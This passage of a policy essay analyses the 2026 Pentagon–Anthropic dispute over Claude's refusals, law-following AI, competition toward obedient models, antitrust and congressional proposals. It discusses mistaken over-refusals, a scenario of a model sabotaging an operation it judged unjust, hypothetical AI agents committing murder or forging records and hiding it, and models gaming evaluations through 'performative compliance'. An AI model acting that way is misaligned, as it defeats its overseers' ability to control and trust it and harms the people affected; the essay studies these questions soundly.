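On the podcast, Michael described a swarm of drones approaching a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep. The defenders want AI to tell the real drones from the decoys and aim a laser at the real ones. He also retold the disputed exchange about a hypersonic missile, and said the missile would leave about two minutes to respond. Whoever is right about the exchange, if a model refused in those two minutes, nobody would have time to reword the request, appeal to the developer or bring in another model.

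The best version of the reliability argument is that a model's refusals are correlated and hard to test for. Commanders already plan for weapons that fail, and firing more shells solves most of the problem when duds are independent. If one shell in fifty is a dud, two shells will both fail only once in 2,500 attempts. But copies of a model tend to refuse together, so running ten of them gains very little. Refusals are also likely to cluster in violent, urgent and unusual requests, which are the hardest to reproduce in peacetime tests. This argument applies far more to built-in refusals than to contract terms.

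CDR Salamander, a blogger on naval affairs, took Michael's side because the story reminded him of "national caveats" in Afghanistan, the conditions that countries in the NATO-led force set on the use of their troops. In his example, a district might have 2,500 soldiers but only 100 who could go on combat missions. He hated working around these conditions, which was part of his job in Kabul, but he could do it because the governments had told the headquarters what their troops would not do. His experience is a good argument against unknown limits but a weaker one against the two bans, which the department had in writing.

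The flight computers in modern fighters also limit what a pilot can do, such as how hard the aircraft can turn. Pilots put up with this because they know the limits and train with them. Nobody can write a manual that sets out a language model's limits in the same way. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and her colleague Gregory Katsas said the department would still have an unpredictable model even if one ignored the talk of kill switches.

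Both judges were right about Claude, and their points apply to any of its competitors. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't reduce that risk, because signing it doesn't change what the supplier's model learned in training. The model might still decline an order, or do something worse, such as mistake a real drone for a decoy. A department worried mainly about reliability would want test results from every supplier, and would treat refusals as one kind of failure among several.

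The argument also makes the department's position on weapons harder to defend. At a hearing on 30 July, its lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons for much the same reason. If a model is so unpredictable that a commander can't count on it to keep working, it is hard to see why the same commander should let it fire without a human involved. The department can answer that it wants to make that decision itself, but that returns to the argument about accountability.

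Developers build in refusals on purpose, unlike other failures, and this one difference favours the department. If two models make equally many mistakes, a commander has good reason to prefer the one whose developer hasn't also trained it to refuse military work.

### The next model

By May the government was arguing mostly that it could not trust Anthropic. Swingle told the judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, and that some might be built into the software without the government's knowledge. On this view, Anthropic's inability to change a deployed model hardly matters, because the department will soon need a new one. Katsas pointed out that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". The appeals court later wrote that the department could not use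 systems "trapped in amber", a phrase that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from the opinion.

The department had some grounds for the worry. Anthropic openly trains its values into Claude, and it told the court that removing the limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values". Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that Michael complained on CNBC about a "different policy preference that is baked into the model". If Anthropic believes Claude should not help with some task, it knows how to train Claude to refuse and might well do so. The department tests each new model before using it, but the tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

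All of this would still be true if Amodei had signed, as the government's lawyers in effect conceded. Any developer that trains new models for the military, not just Anthropic, could hide something in one, and the district court observed that many defence software suppliers could do the same with an update. Since the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, its case against Anthropic in particular depended on how the company had behaved.

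Anthropic's behaviour is weak evidence of a plan to deceive anyone. It stated its objections openly, whereas a company planning to sabotage the next model would have done better to sign the clause and keep quiet. The negotiations also count against Swingle's prediction of new red lines, because Anthropic gave up most of its old ones. Michael remembers 25 pages of restrictions when he first read the contracts, and by February the dispute was over two restrictions.

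In his memorandum, Michael counted publicity heavily against Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and he listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Officials may reasonably find that irritating in a supplier, but treating it as a sign of untrustworthiness rewards the wrong conduct. Other developers will learn to keep their reservations to themselves, and the department will know less about what their models might decline. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's fear of AI systems with hidden loyalties applies more naturally to a supplier that objects to nothing than to one that objects publicly.

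Still, a buyer doesn't need proof of sabotage to prefer another supplier. If two companies offer equally opaque models and one has said it considers some of the buyer's lawful work wrong, the buyer can reasonably expect more refusals from that company and buy from the other.

### What a buyer can fairly ask for

Hardly anyone in the dispute denied the department's right to change suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it. The district court, which ruled against the department on nearly everything else, called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The disagreement was over what else the government could do to a supplier it no longer wanted. Michael's complaint about depending on one vendor is also a reason to buy from several, which would protect the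 department against price rises and bankruptcies as well as refusals.

A buyer can also reasonably want to know in advance what a model will refuse. Without dropping any limits, the developer could list the subjects on which it has trained the model to refuse, run the buyer's own prompts before delivery, and tell the buyer when a new version behaves differently. The refusals would then be roughly like national caveats, which were irritating but which officers at a headquarters could plan around.

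Disclosure works best for refusals that depend on the subject of a request. Anthropic can tell any customer that Claude will not help to make a nerve agent, and the customer can check this with a few hundred test prompts. Anthropic cannot say with the same confidence whether Claude would compile the files on the president's three hundred opponents, because Claude would have to judge whether the request was legitimate. The more a refusal depends on judgment, the less a developer can promise about it in advance. A buyer that insists on certainty will therefore push developers towards fixed rules, or towards dropping refusals based on legitimacy.

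## The case for buying models that can refuse

Democracies already require their soldiers to refuse some orders. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, although he testified that he had been following orders. Those who want governments to buy AI systems that can refuse argue that a system doing a soldier's or an official's work should also refuse some orders.

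### What a soldier must refuse

The soldier's duty to refuse is narrow. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it risks being wrong. The presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can plead obedience as a defence, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

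Disagreeing with a policy, even on constitutional grounds, does not entitle a soldier to refuse an order. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because he considered the deployment illegal. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

A model held to this standard would refuse very little. It would probably accept both uses that Anthropic banned, since neither analysing lawfully purchased data about Americans nor using an autonomous weapon against enemy troops is patently illegal. The order to compile files on three hundred of the president's opponents is a closer case. US law makes tax returns confidential, and a president who wants to see one has to sign a personal request that names the taxpayer and gives a reason. The model should therefore refuse to collect the tax filings unless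 someone produced the signed requests. It might well still collect the social media posts, which anyone can read.

An army can question a soldier who refuses an order, and put him on trial if it thinks he was wrong. The risk of prison deters frivolous refusals, and the trial settles whether the order was lawful, which helps the next soldier who receives one like it. A model faces no such penalty, and the reason it gives may have little to do with what caused it to refuse. An army can also replace one soldier who refuses, but thousands of copies of a model decide alike, so a mistaken refusal could stop the same job everywhere. Likewise, a wording that gets an illegal order past one copy will probably get it past all of them.

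The threat of punishment also deters soldiers from obeying criminal orders, since a soldier who shoots prisoners on command may later stand trial. This threat doesn't deter a model, so it has to be trained to refuse such orders.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a standard for that training. A law-following AI serves its principal, the person or organisation giving it instructions, but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but would break the law whenever it expected the benefit to its principal to outweigh the risk of legal penalties. A henchman might still obey most laws most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped with drugs in the car.

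The standard is less demanding than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they accept that an agent might sometimes do something that could turn out to be illegal. They rely on language models to read statutes and case law, and to consult human lawyers in hard cases. Programmers therefore don't have to translate statutes into code, which many legal scholars had assumed would be necessary and doubted anyone could do well.

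One of their examples is set in 2032. A president who is losing her campaign for re-election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who was responsible. The killing would be murder even if the courts held that the president was immune from prosecution. A human soldier would have had a duty to disobey the order, but agents built only to please the president would have no reason to refuse it.

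A less dramatic and probably more realistic example is set in a prison. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which leaves the prisoner with permanent damage. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, he may have nobody to sue. The agent is not a person under the relevant statute, the medical staff believed the note, and in some states the government is immune.

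The prison case helps explain why O'Keefe and colleagues think government agents need this design most. Officials obey the law partly because they fear prosecution and lawsuits. An AI agent has no such fear, and immunity rules protect the state that deploys it. With obedient agents, an aspiring dictator would also no longer need human cooperation. Because penalties after the fact work poorly here, O'Keefe and colleagues would require the government to test an agent before giving it a sensitive role, and to deploy it only if it reached a minimum score. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that officials should verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to".

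O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect buyers to demand built-in legal constraints unprompted. They call every such constraint "a tax on the principal's goals" and predict considerable demand for AI systems that will break the law on a principal's behalf, which is one reason they want legislation. Without a legal requirement, an agency or company would need its own reason to buy a system with these constraints.

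### What the buyer gains

The people who sign a contract for an AI system are rarely the ones who use it. A large ministry might give tens of thousands of employees access to the same model. A few of them will want to look up a former spouse, sell a file to a newspaper or, like the warden, punish someone who annoyed them. A model that refuses these requests protects the ministry from its own staff. Companies have the same problem, since middle managers sometimes break the law to meet targets and hide it from their superiors. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI henchman might also hide its crimes from its principal, so that the principal could plausibly deny knowing about them. A chief executive might find this convenient at first, but not once the crimes were investigated.

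A ministry can control its own staff without buying a model that can refuse the minister. It can restrict access, log activity and use a model that ranks the minister's instructions above a clerk's. These measures don't protect against a minister who abuses the system, so those the minister answers to, such as the legislature that voted the money, have good reason to want a model that can refuse ministers. The argument about rogue insiders is therefore more persuasive to those who oversee an operator, such as parliaments and company boards, than to the person in charge.

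Companies also want to avoid liability. If an agent commits fraud while working for a bank, the victims will sue the bank. Some legal scholars would hold organisations liable for the wrongs of their AI agents, much as employers are liable for the wrongs of their employees. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that using an agent that isn't designed to follow the law could count as negligence if someone is hurt. Under such rules, buying a model that refuses to commit fraud would be a cheap way for a company to limit its liability.

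Government agencies have less to fear from lawsuits, but their officials can still face prosecution. In March 2026 four human rights and legal groups filed a brief supporting neither side in the California case. They argued that the military's use of Claude exposed company officers and US officials to prosecution at home and abroad, according to Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights, Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026). A commander worried about prosecution might welcome a refusal as a warning. He might just as easily fear it, because a record that the model refused and he went ahead anyway would be strong evidence against him.

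A buyer also has to think about who will inherit the system. Officials who trust themselves with a model that carries out every instruction will eventually leave their successors that same model, already connected to the tax and police records. A party that expects to lose an election some day should want limits that its opponents cannot quickly remove. A usage policy offers little such protection. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, regarded the restrictions on Claude as a legacy of the Biden administration and demanded that Anthropic drop them.

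A built-in refusal would last longer, but only until the new government installed another model. That might take months, which could matter in a disputed election but would make little difference over a four-year term. Politicians also seldom consider that they might lose office when they buy equipment. A legislature in which both parties expect to spend time in opposition is more likely than a president to be persuaded by this argument.

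### Amodei's two grounds

Amodei's argument for the surveillance ban was that existing law was not written for AI. It is the only one of his reasons for the two bans that concerns the abuse of power. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported this view in a brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argued that no statute forbids the warrantless purchases of data that worried Amodei. They also argued that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of how far the Constitution protects data people have shared with third parties, and that existing legal protections are weakly enforced.

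If all this is right, a law-following AI would not help, because it would build the profiles. Amodei wanted a limit that goes beyond the law until Congress acts, which is much harder for a private company to defend than a refusal to commit murder. O'Keefe and colleagues' main argument for law-following AI is that legislatures and courts have a legitimacy that developers lack, though they do not say that law should be the only constraint on AI agents. On surveillance, that argument favours the Pentagon. Amodei can reply that Congress never considered machines that could combine everyone's purchased records, so its silence is poor evidence of consent. He may well be right, but he would still be relying on his own judgment about what Congress would want.

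He objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of competence, saying that current models make too many mistakes. The usage policy, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, similarly describes the forbidden applications as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A crane manufacturer sets a load limit for a similar reason, without any view on what its customers should build.

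A buyer should find a limit based on a model's competence fairly easy to accept, since an army does not want a weapon that hits its own troops. Tests could show that the limit is out of date, though someone would have to repeat them for each new model. But if the buyer's own tests convinced it that a model was accurate enough, it could fairly ask why the supplier's opinion should prevail. Concerns about competence also don't support refusals based on legitimacy, which are meant to hold however capable the model becomes.

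Amodei was also asking the department for a promise. Someone could accept both of his reasons and still conclude that the limits belonged in the contract.

### Retired commanders and rival engineers

A group of 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, backed Anthropic in the California case (Newsday, 2026). According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix's *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (2026), the group accused civilian leaders of misusing national security powers as "retribution" against a company that had displeased them. It also warned that the designation could damage the military's partnerships with technology companies, and with them its access to the best equipment. In April, former service secretaries told the D.C. Circuit that the designation undermined the military's adherence to the rule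 of law (MLex, *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military*, 2026).

These objections are to the punishment, so a retired admiral could agree with all of them and still want the Pentagon to buy a fully obedient model from another company. The briefs show that senior military figures did not consider a supplier with two reservations an enemy, but not that they wanted to buy from such a supplier.

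More than 30 employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting the company, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Lima-Strong and Hendrix later put the number at nearly 50. Writing in a personal capacity, the employees said that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and found another supplier. They also defended Anthropic's bans, writing that even the best systems of March 2026 could not safely pick and kill targets without human involvement, and that nobody should use them for the mass surveillance of Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that, in a separate letter, Google and OpenAI employees urged their executives to "stand together" and keep refusing the department's demands.

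The employees' view deserves some weight because they know the technology and took this view even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But the two companies employ well over a hundred thousand people, and fifty volunteers are weak evidence of what the rest think. They also work for companies that sell AI, so their support is better evidence that developers will face internal pressure to keep some limits than that any government will want to pay for those limits.

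### Few, published and tested in advance

The main objection to models that can refuse is that whoever trains the model decides what counts as legitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues take this objection seriously, and cite what happened in early 2024 when Google tried to make its Gemini model's pictures more diverse. Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to depict a white couple while depicting couples of other races. Critics attributed the results to the politics of Google's staff. A company that can make such a mistake with pictures could make a worse one when deciding which government orders are legitimate.

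Defenders of built-in refusals can reply that a developer could keep them few and predictable. It could limit them to acts that almost everyone recognises as crimes, much as military law limits a soldier's duty to refuse orders to those that are patently illegal. It could also publish the list and let the buyer test the model against it before paying. O'Keefe and colleagues would at least require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. They add that law, unlike ethics, has recognised sources and courts to settle disputes.

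This is a good reply to the complaint that a supplier holds an unpredictable veto, since a short list that the buyer has read and tested is hardly a veto. It is less convincing on who interprets the list. The methods that Kolt and colleagues list include keeping to a statute's words and looking to its purpose, and two models using these different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same order. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, but many of the rules that bind the executive never come before a court. They also ask whether an agent that rejected the president's official reading of a law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret law for the executive branch. If agents deferred to the courts instead, a district judge might be able to redirect every agent in the government with one ruling.

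O'Keefe and colleagues leave these questions open. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on law-following AI, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without trying to state a consensus.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of the proposal, warns that testing can miss "performative compliance", in which a model refuses every illegal order in the test but carries out some of them in service. Experiments have found that capable models can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour to pass. Hernandez Delgado also argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law may look for the closest legal way to achieve a forbidden result. Training it on the spirit of the law would require moral judgment, which brings back the dispute over whose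 morality it should follow.

Keeping the list short also has a drawback. Murdering a rival would certainly be on it, but compiling files on three hundred campaigners might not be, because many of the individual steps are legal. Publishing the list would also show the president's staff which requests to reword. Developers can make refusals more acceptable to buyers by limiting them to flagrant crimes, but a government sliding into abuse could still use the model to do a lot of harm before it needed to commit such a crime.

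If the buyer runs the tests, a government that intends to misuse the model can test models as thoroughly as an honest one would, then choose one that doesn't refuse. Testing before purchase protects the public only if someone independent of the operator, such as a legislature or an outside auditor, sets the pass mark and sees the results. For models on classified networks, very few people outside the executive branch have the clearance to do that.

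## The case that competition will produce fully obedient models

People who are pessimistic about built-in refusals expect some developer to sell a model that never refuses, because large buyers such as armies, ministries and banks would rather have a model that does what they tell it. In their scenario, one developer offers such a model first, perhaps because its products are otherwise worse than its competitors'. The competitors lose contracts, and with them some of the money to train better models, so they remove their own refusals to win the buyers back. This could happen even if every developer would prefer a world in which all models refuse to help with a coup, because each would still have a reason to sell one that obeys.

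### Who expects a race, and who doubts it

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) state this argument most clearly, though they doubt it. In *The importance of AI character*, also available as Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, they claim that developers' choices about how obedient, honest or cooperative to make their models will greatly affect society. The main objection they consider is that competition for profit, public approval and military power will leave developers little choice. Such competition might produce models without refusals "in some contexts", and their example is the military.

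In one of their scenarios, a developer loses such a competition after training a model of exemplary character that the armed forces use widely. The model concludes that a controversial operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the developer of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's model that only follows instructions. In Washington, two contract clauses were enough to cause a similar switch.

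O'Keefe and colleagues are closer to the pessimists. They want legislation partly because they expect buyers to demand AI systems that break the law. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, focuses more on how governments buy. Rosen points out the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids. Instead it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while finalising an agreement with OpenAI, which Rosen thinks may have a chilling effect across the industry. A buyer this large can make competition produce obedient models sooner by punishing a supplier that refuses its demands.

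There was some evidence of a race before the break. In February the Pentagon was pressing four developers to accept "all lawful purposes", and a senior official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three competitors had agreed and the other two were being more flexible than Anthropic. All three had already agreed that, for their Pentagon work, they would lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The official had an obvious reason to say that competitors were giving way, because the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic. But the official also admitted that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, which would have reduced the pressure on Anthropic.

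### What a mistaken refusal costs the buyer

How much refusal a buyer will put up with depends on how much better the refusing model is. Suppose an agency can choose between two models for routine work. A finished task is worth v_R to the agency if the refusing model does it and v_O if an obedient rival does it, after allowing for price and ordinary errors. The refusing model mistakenly declines a fraction r of the tasks. Each time, the agency loses v_R and pays k more in delay and staff time. An average task is then worth (1 − r)v_R − rk with the refusing model, so the agency should prefer that model only if

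r < (v_R − v_O) / (v_R + k)

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. A task is worth $104 with the refusing model and $100 with the rival, and a mistaken refusal costs an extra $300. The agency can then tolerate mistaken refusals on at most 4/404, or 0.99%, of tasks. If the rival improves until the lead is $1, the limit falls to 0.25%. The table gives the agency's gain or loss from choosing the refusing model for 100,000 tasks, with v_R fixed at $104.

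| Lead over the obedient rival | 0.1% mistakenly refused | 0.5% mistakenly refused | 1% mistakenly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 a task | +$360,000 | +$198,000 | −$4,000 |
| $1 a task | +$60,000 | −$102,000 | −$304,000 |
| None | −$40,000 | −$202,000 | −$404,000 |

A developer whose model is clearly better than its rivals' can still sell it if it sometimes refuses. But if a rival's model is just as good and never refuses, a buyer who cares only about capability and obedience will choose the rival's, even if the developer's model rarely refuses.

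Justified refusals hardly affect this kind of purchase. Suppose one task in a million is an order that the model ought to refuse, and that carrying it out would cost the agency $100,000 in lawsuits and inquiries. Refusing such orders saves the agency an average of ten cents per task, while mistaken refusals at a rate of 0.1% cost it about forty cents per task. Abuses would have to be much more common, or cost the agency much more, to determine which model it buys. Often they mainly harm other people. If the agency compiles files on three hundred campaigners who oppose the president, the campaigners suffer most of the harm, which doesn't appear in the agency's accounts.

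A president who wants those files loses nothing personally by giving up the better model, because the $360,000 is public money. The refusal was worth ten cents per task to the agency, but it is his reason to buy the other model. An institution may therefore be better off with a model that can refuse and still end up with an obedient one, because the person who signs the contract has different interests.

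The extra cost k also varies widely between jobs. If a mistaken refusal during an attack on a base would cost $1 million, the limit falls to about four tasks in a million, and no developer could plausibly demonstrate a rate that low. The same army could reasonably buy a refusing model for its offices and a non-refusing one for its air defences.

A model that obeys every *lawful* instruction is also at a disadvantage against a rival that obeys every instruction, because it will sometimes misjudge what is lawful and refuse a lawful instruction by mistake. Competition over refusals alone would push developers to make models more obedient than the Pentagon asked for. Fear of liability pushes the other way, probably more strongly for a bank than for an army.

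Pentagon officials gave up Claude, and with it the lead, because they would not let a supplier set conditions. The arithmetic above does not explain that decision, since contract terms cause no mistaken refusals. Buyers who value control will demand obedience even when refusals do them little harm, so the formula probably understates how strong the race argument is for governments.

### Leads that last a few months

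The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and are now four to six months ahead, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. One cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Several Chinese developers then release the resulting models with open weights, so anyone can download and alter them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by six to ten months in 2025, and by four to seven months by mid-2026.

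Just Security adds that users can cheaply train the refusals out of an open-weight model. A buyer who wants a fully obedient model therefore need not wait for competition to make a supplier give in, provided it can accept a model a few months behind the leading ones and has the engineers to run it. US agencies have fewer models to choose from because the defence policy act for 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek, as LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) notes. Most other buyers face no such ban.

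### Google and Project Maven

Something like this race has happened once before. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring AI into military work, and Google supplied software that picked out objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and some resigned. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

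Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and its Maven Smart System became one of the military's main tools for finding and choosing targets. In October 2018 Microsoft said it would sell AI and other advanced technology to the Pentagon. According to court filings, the Maven system ran a government version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, during the 2026 war with Iran and supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. Google deleted its promises about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

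This fits the prediction about the military well, since Google's withdrawal at most delayed the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence that lost sales force a company to follow its competitors. Google kept its promises for more than six years, and Maven was a tiny contract for a company of its size. When Google dropped the promises, its executives wrote about a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That competition is between countries, and Google might have dropped its promises because of it even if Palantir had never won a contract.

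In Project Maven, the refusal came from Google as a company rather than from its software. Reporters noticed when Google deleted its written promises, but they would probably never find out if a developer quietly trained a refusal out of a military model. That makes a built-in refusal easier to abandon than a written promise.

### How much freedom developers have

MacAskill and Davidson think competition leaves developers more freedom over how their models behave than the argument assumes. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently from one another, and companies with very different cultures succeed. There may be only a handful of leading developers, or just one for a crucial period, and a country far enough ahead could be selective about how its military models behave without falling behind.

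Their best point is that constitutional crises are too rare for market pressure to directly shape how a model behaves in one. A developer could therefore train a model to refuse to help with a coup and lose hardly any ordinary sales. The break-even formula supports this, as long as the training doesn't also make the model overly cautious about routine police or payroll work.

The Pentagon's behaviour counts against MacAskill and Davidson's argument, because it rejected two bans that should have barely restricted it. A buyer that objects to suppliers setting any limits will not accept one just because it restricts little. MacAskill and Davidson partly anticipate this. In a second version of their scenario about the controversial operation, the model follows clear rules that both political parties helped to write and the public could test beforehand, and it helps with the operation. They recommend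 working with those in power to establish in advance which rules they would accept. That would answer some of the complaints about unelected executives, though a government planning a coup would hardly agree to a rule against helping with one.

Developers might also keep refusals to protect their reputations. MacAskill and Davidson think people might come to expect AI systems to have ethical commitments and be horrified when one helps with something vile. Or people might instead come to see AI as an extension of the user's will and expect it to help with anything legal. The expectation that takes hold could depend on the first products people get used to, so a developer that keeps its refusals now may make them easier to keep later.

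But customers can only reward behaviour they can observe. Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval* argues that reading a developer's principles can't show anyone how its model responds to powerful people, and that outsiders need to run repeatable tests. It also asks whether testers should treat an official as a normal user or as "an extremely determined jailbreaker", meaning someone who keeps rewording a request until the model gives in. A president's staff seem closer to the jailbreaker, since they have plenty of time and a strong motive. Outsiders can test only the models they can access. A developer could keep refusals in its public product, where they earn goodwill, and leave them out of the version on classified networks.

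Staff are better placed to notice. At Google they ended the Maven contract, and in February Axios reported unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon at all. Developers compete hard for such people and can't easily ignore them. But staff pressure works on only one company at a time. Google's employees had no influence over Palantir, whose staff presumably knew when they joined that it sold to the military.

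### Could developers refuse together?

If every leading developer kept the same limits, none would lose a sale to the others. The Google and OpenAI employees who urged their executives to "stand together" were asking for roughly this. Each company may decide on its own to keep a limit, but an agreement between competitors about what they will not sell can break antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. AI developers would also be competitors acting together against a government buyer, though it might help them that they would not be asking for more money.

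Just Security warns that even an agreement to delay risky models could resemble a restriction on output, which courts may condemn without weighing its benefits. When courts do weigh the benefits, arguments based on public safety have had little success. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been so cautious about this legal risk that they have not discussed how to counter distillation by Chinese companies, even though Washington fully supports them on this. They are therefore unlikely to discuss refusing the Pentagon.

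Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would loosen these rules. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let competitors agree to delay or limit the release, use or training of AI, but only to reduce a listed security risk. Google supported the bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). An article in Just Security also supports it, but the article is not neutral, because its writers' Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

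The bill would do little for refusals based on legitimacy. Its six risks are

- theft or hostile use of AI by countries such as China and Russia
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- damage to critical infrastructure
- loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in ways that make these dangers likely
- unauthorised access to models

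The list omits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and help with seizing power. Some autonomous weapons might fit under loss of oversight on a strained reading, but files that officials order through an account they are entitled to use would not fit any category.

The bill's procedure is also awkward for developers who want to agree with each other to refuse an administration's orders, because they would have to tell that administration first. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they limited anything, and the department, which defended the Pentagon against Anthropic, could ask a court to stop them. The bill would keep the notice from the public.

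A pact would also fail if one capable developer stayed out. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, does not. Rivalry might have kept some developers from cooperating even without antitrust law.

### What Congress has proposed

A statute would bind every supplier and buyer. If Congress prohibited a military use of AI, an "any lawful use" clause would stop covering it without renegotiation, and no developer could win a contract by allowing that use. Rosen argues that contracts cannot do this. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is internal policy, so the executive can rewrite it without Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it.

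On 17 March, two weeks after the designation, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, the proposal closest to Anthropic's two bans. The bill would forbid the department to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, to spy on Americans with AI, or to launch nuclear weapons with AI, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The bill's entry in AIP's tracker of science legislation, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors and no action after that date.

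A standalone bill rarely passes, so supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Schiff was already considering it in March as a way to limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Slotkin expected the committee to include her limits in its starting text, and told NOTUS that this would be a sign of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

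The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, found that it largely followed a different bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase from the directive that has never been clearly defined. To make the phrase more concrete, the text would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, and AI would be barred from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

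The committee sets these conditions on autonomous weapons but otherwise endorses them, urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so it would probably not have persuaded Amodei to drop the surveillance ban. It may do more to address his concern about unreliable weapons because it sets criteria for testing, but the Pentagon office that would run the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

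The House version would require less of the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but could decide most of the detail itself. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Members also added a renewal of the Defense Production Act until 2031. Hegseth had threatened to use that law against Anthropic, so a bill that might limit the Pentagon's use of AI would also extend one of its ways to compel suppliers.

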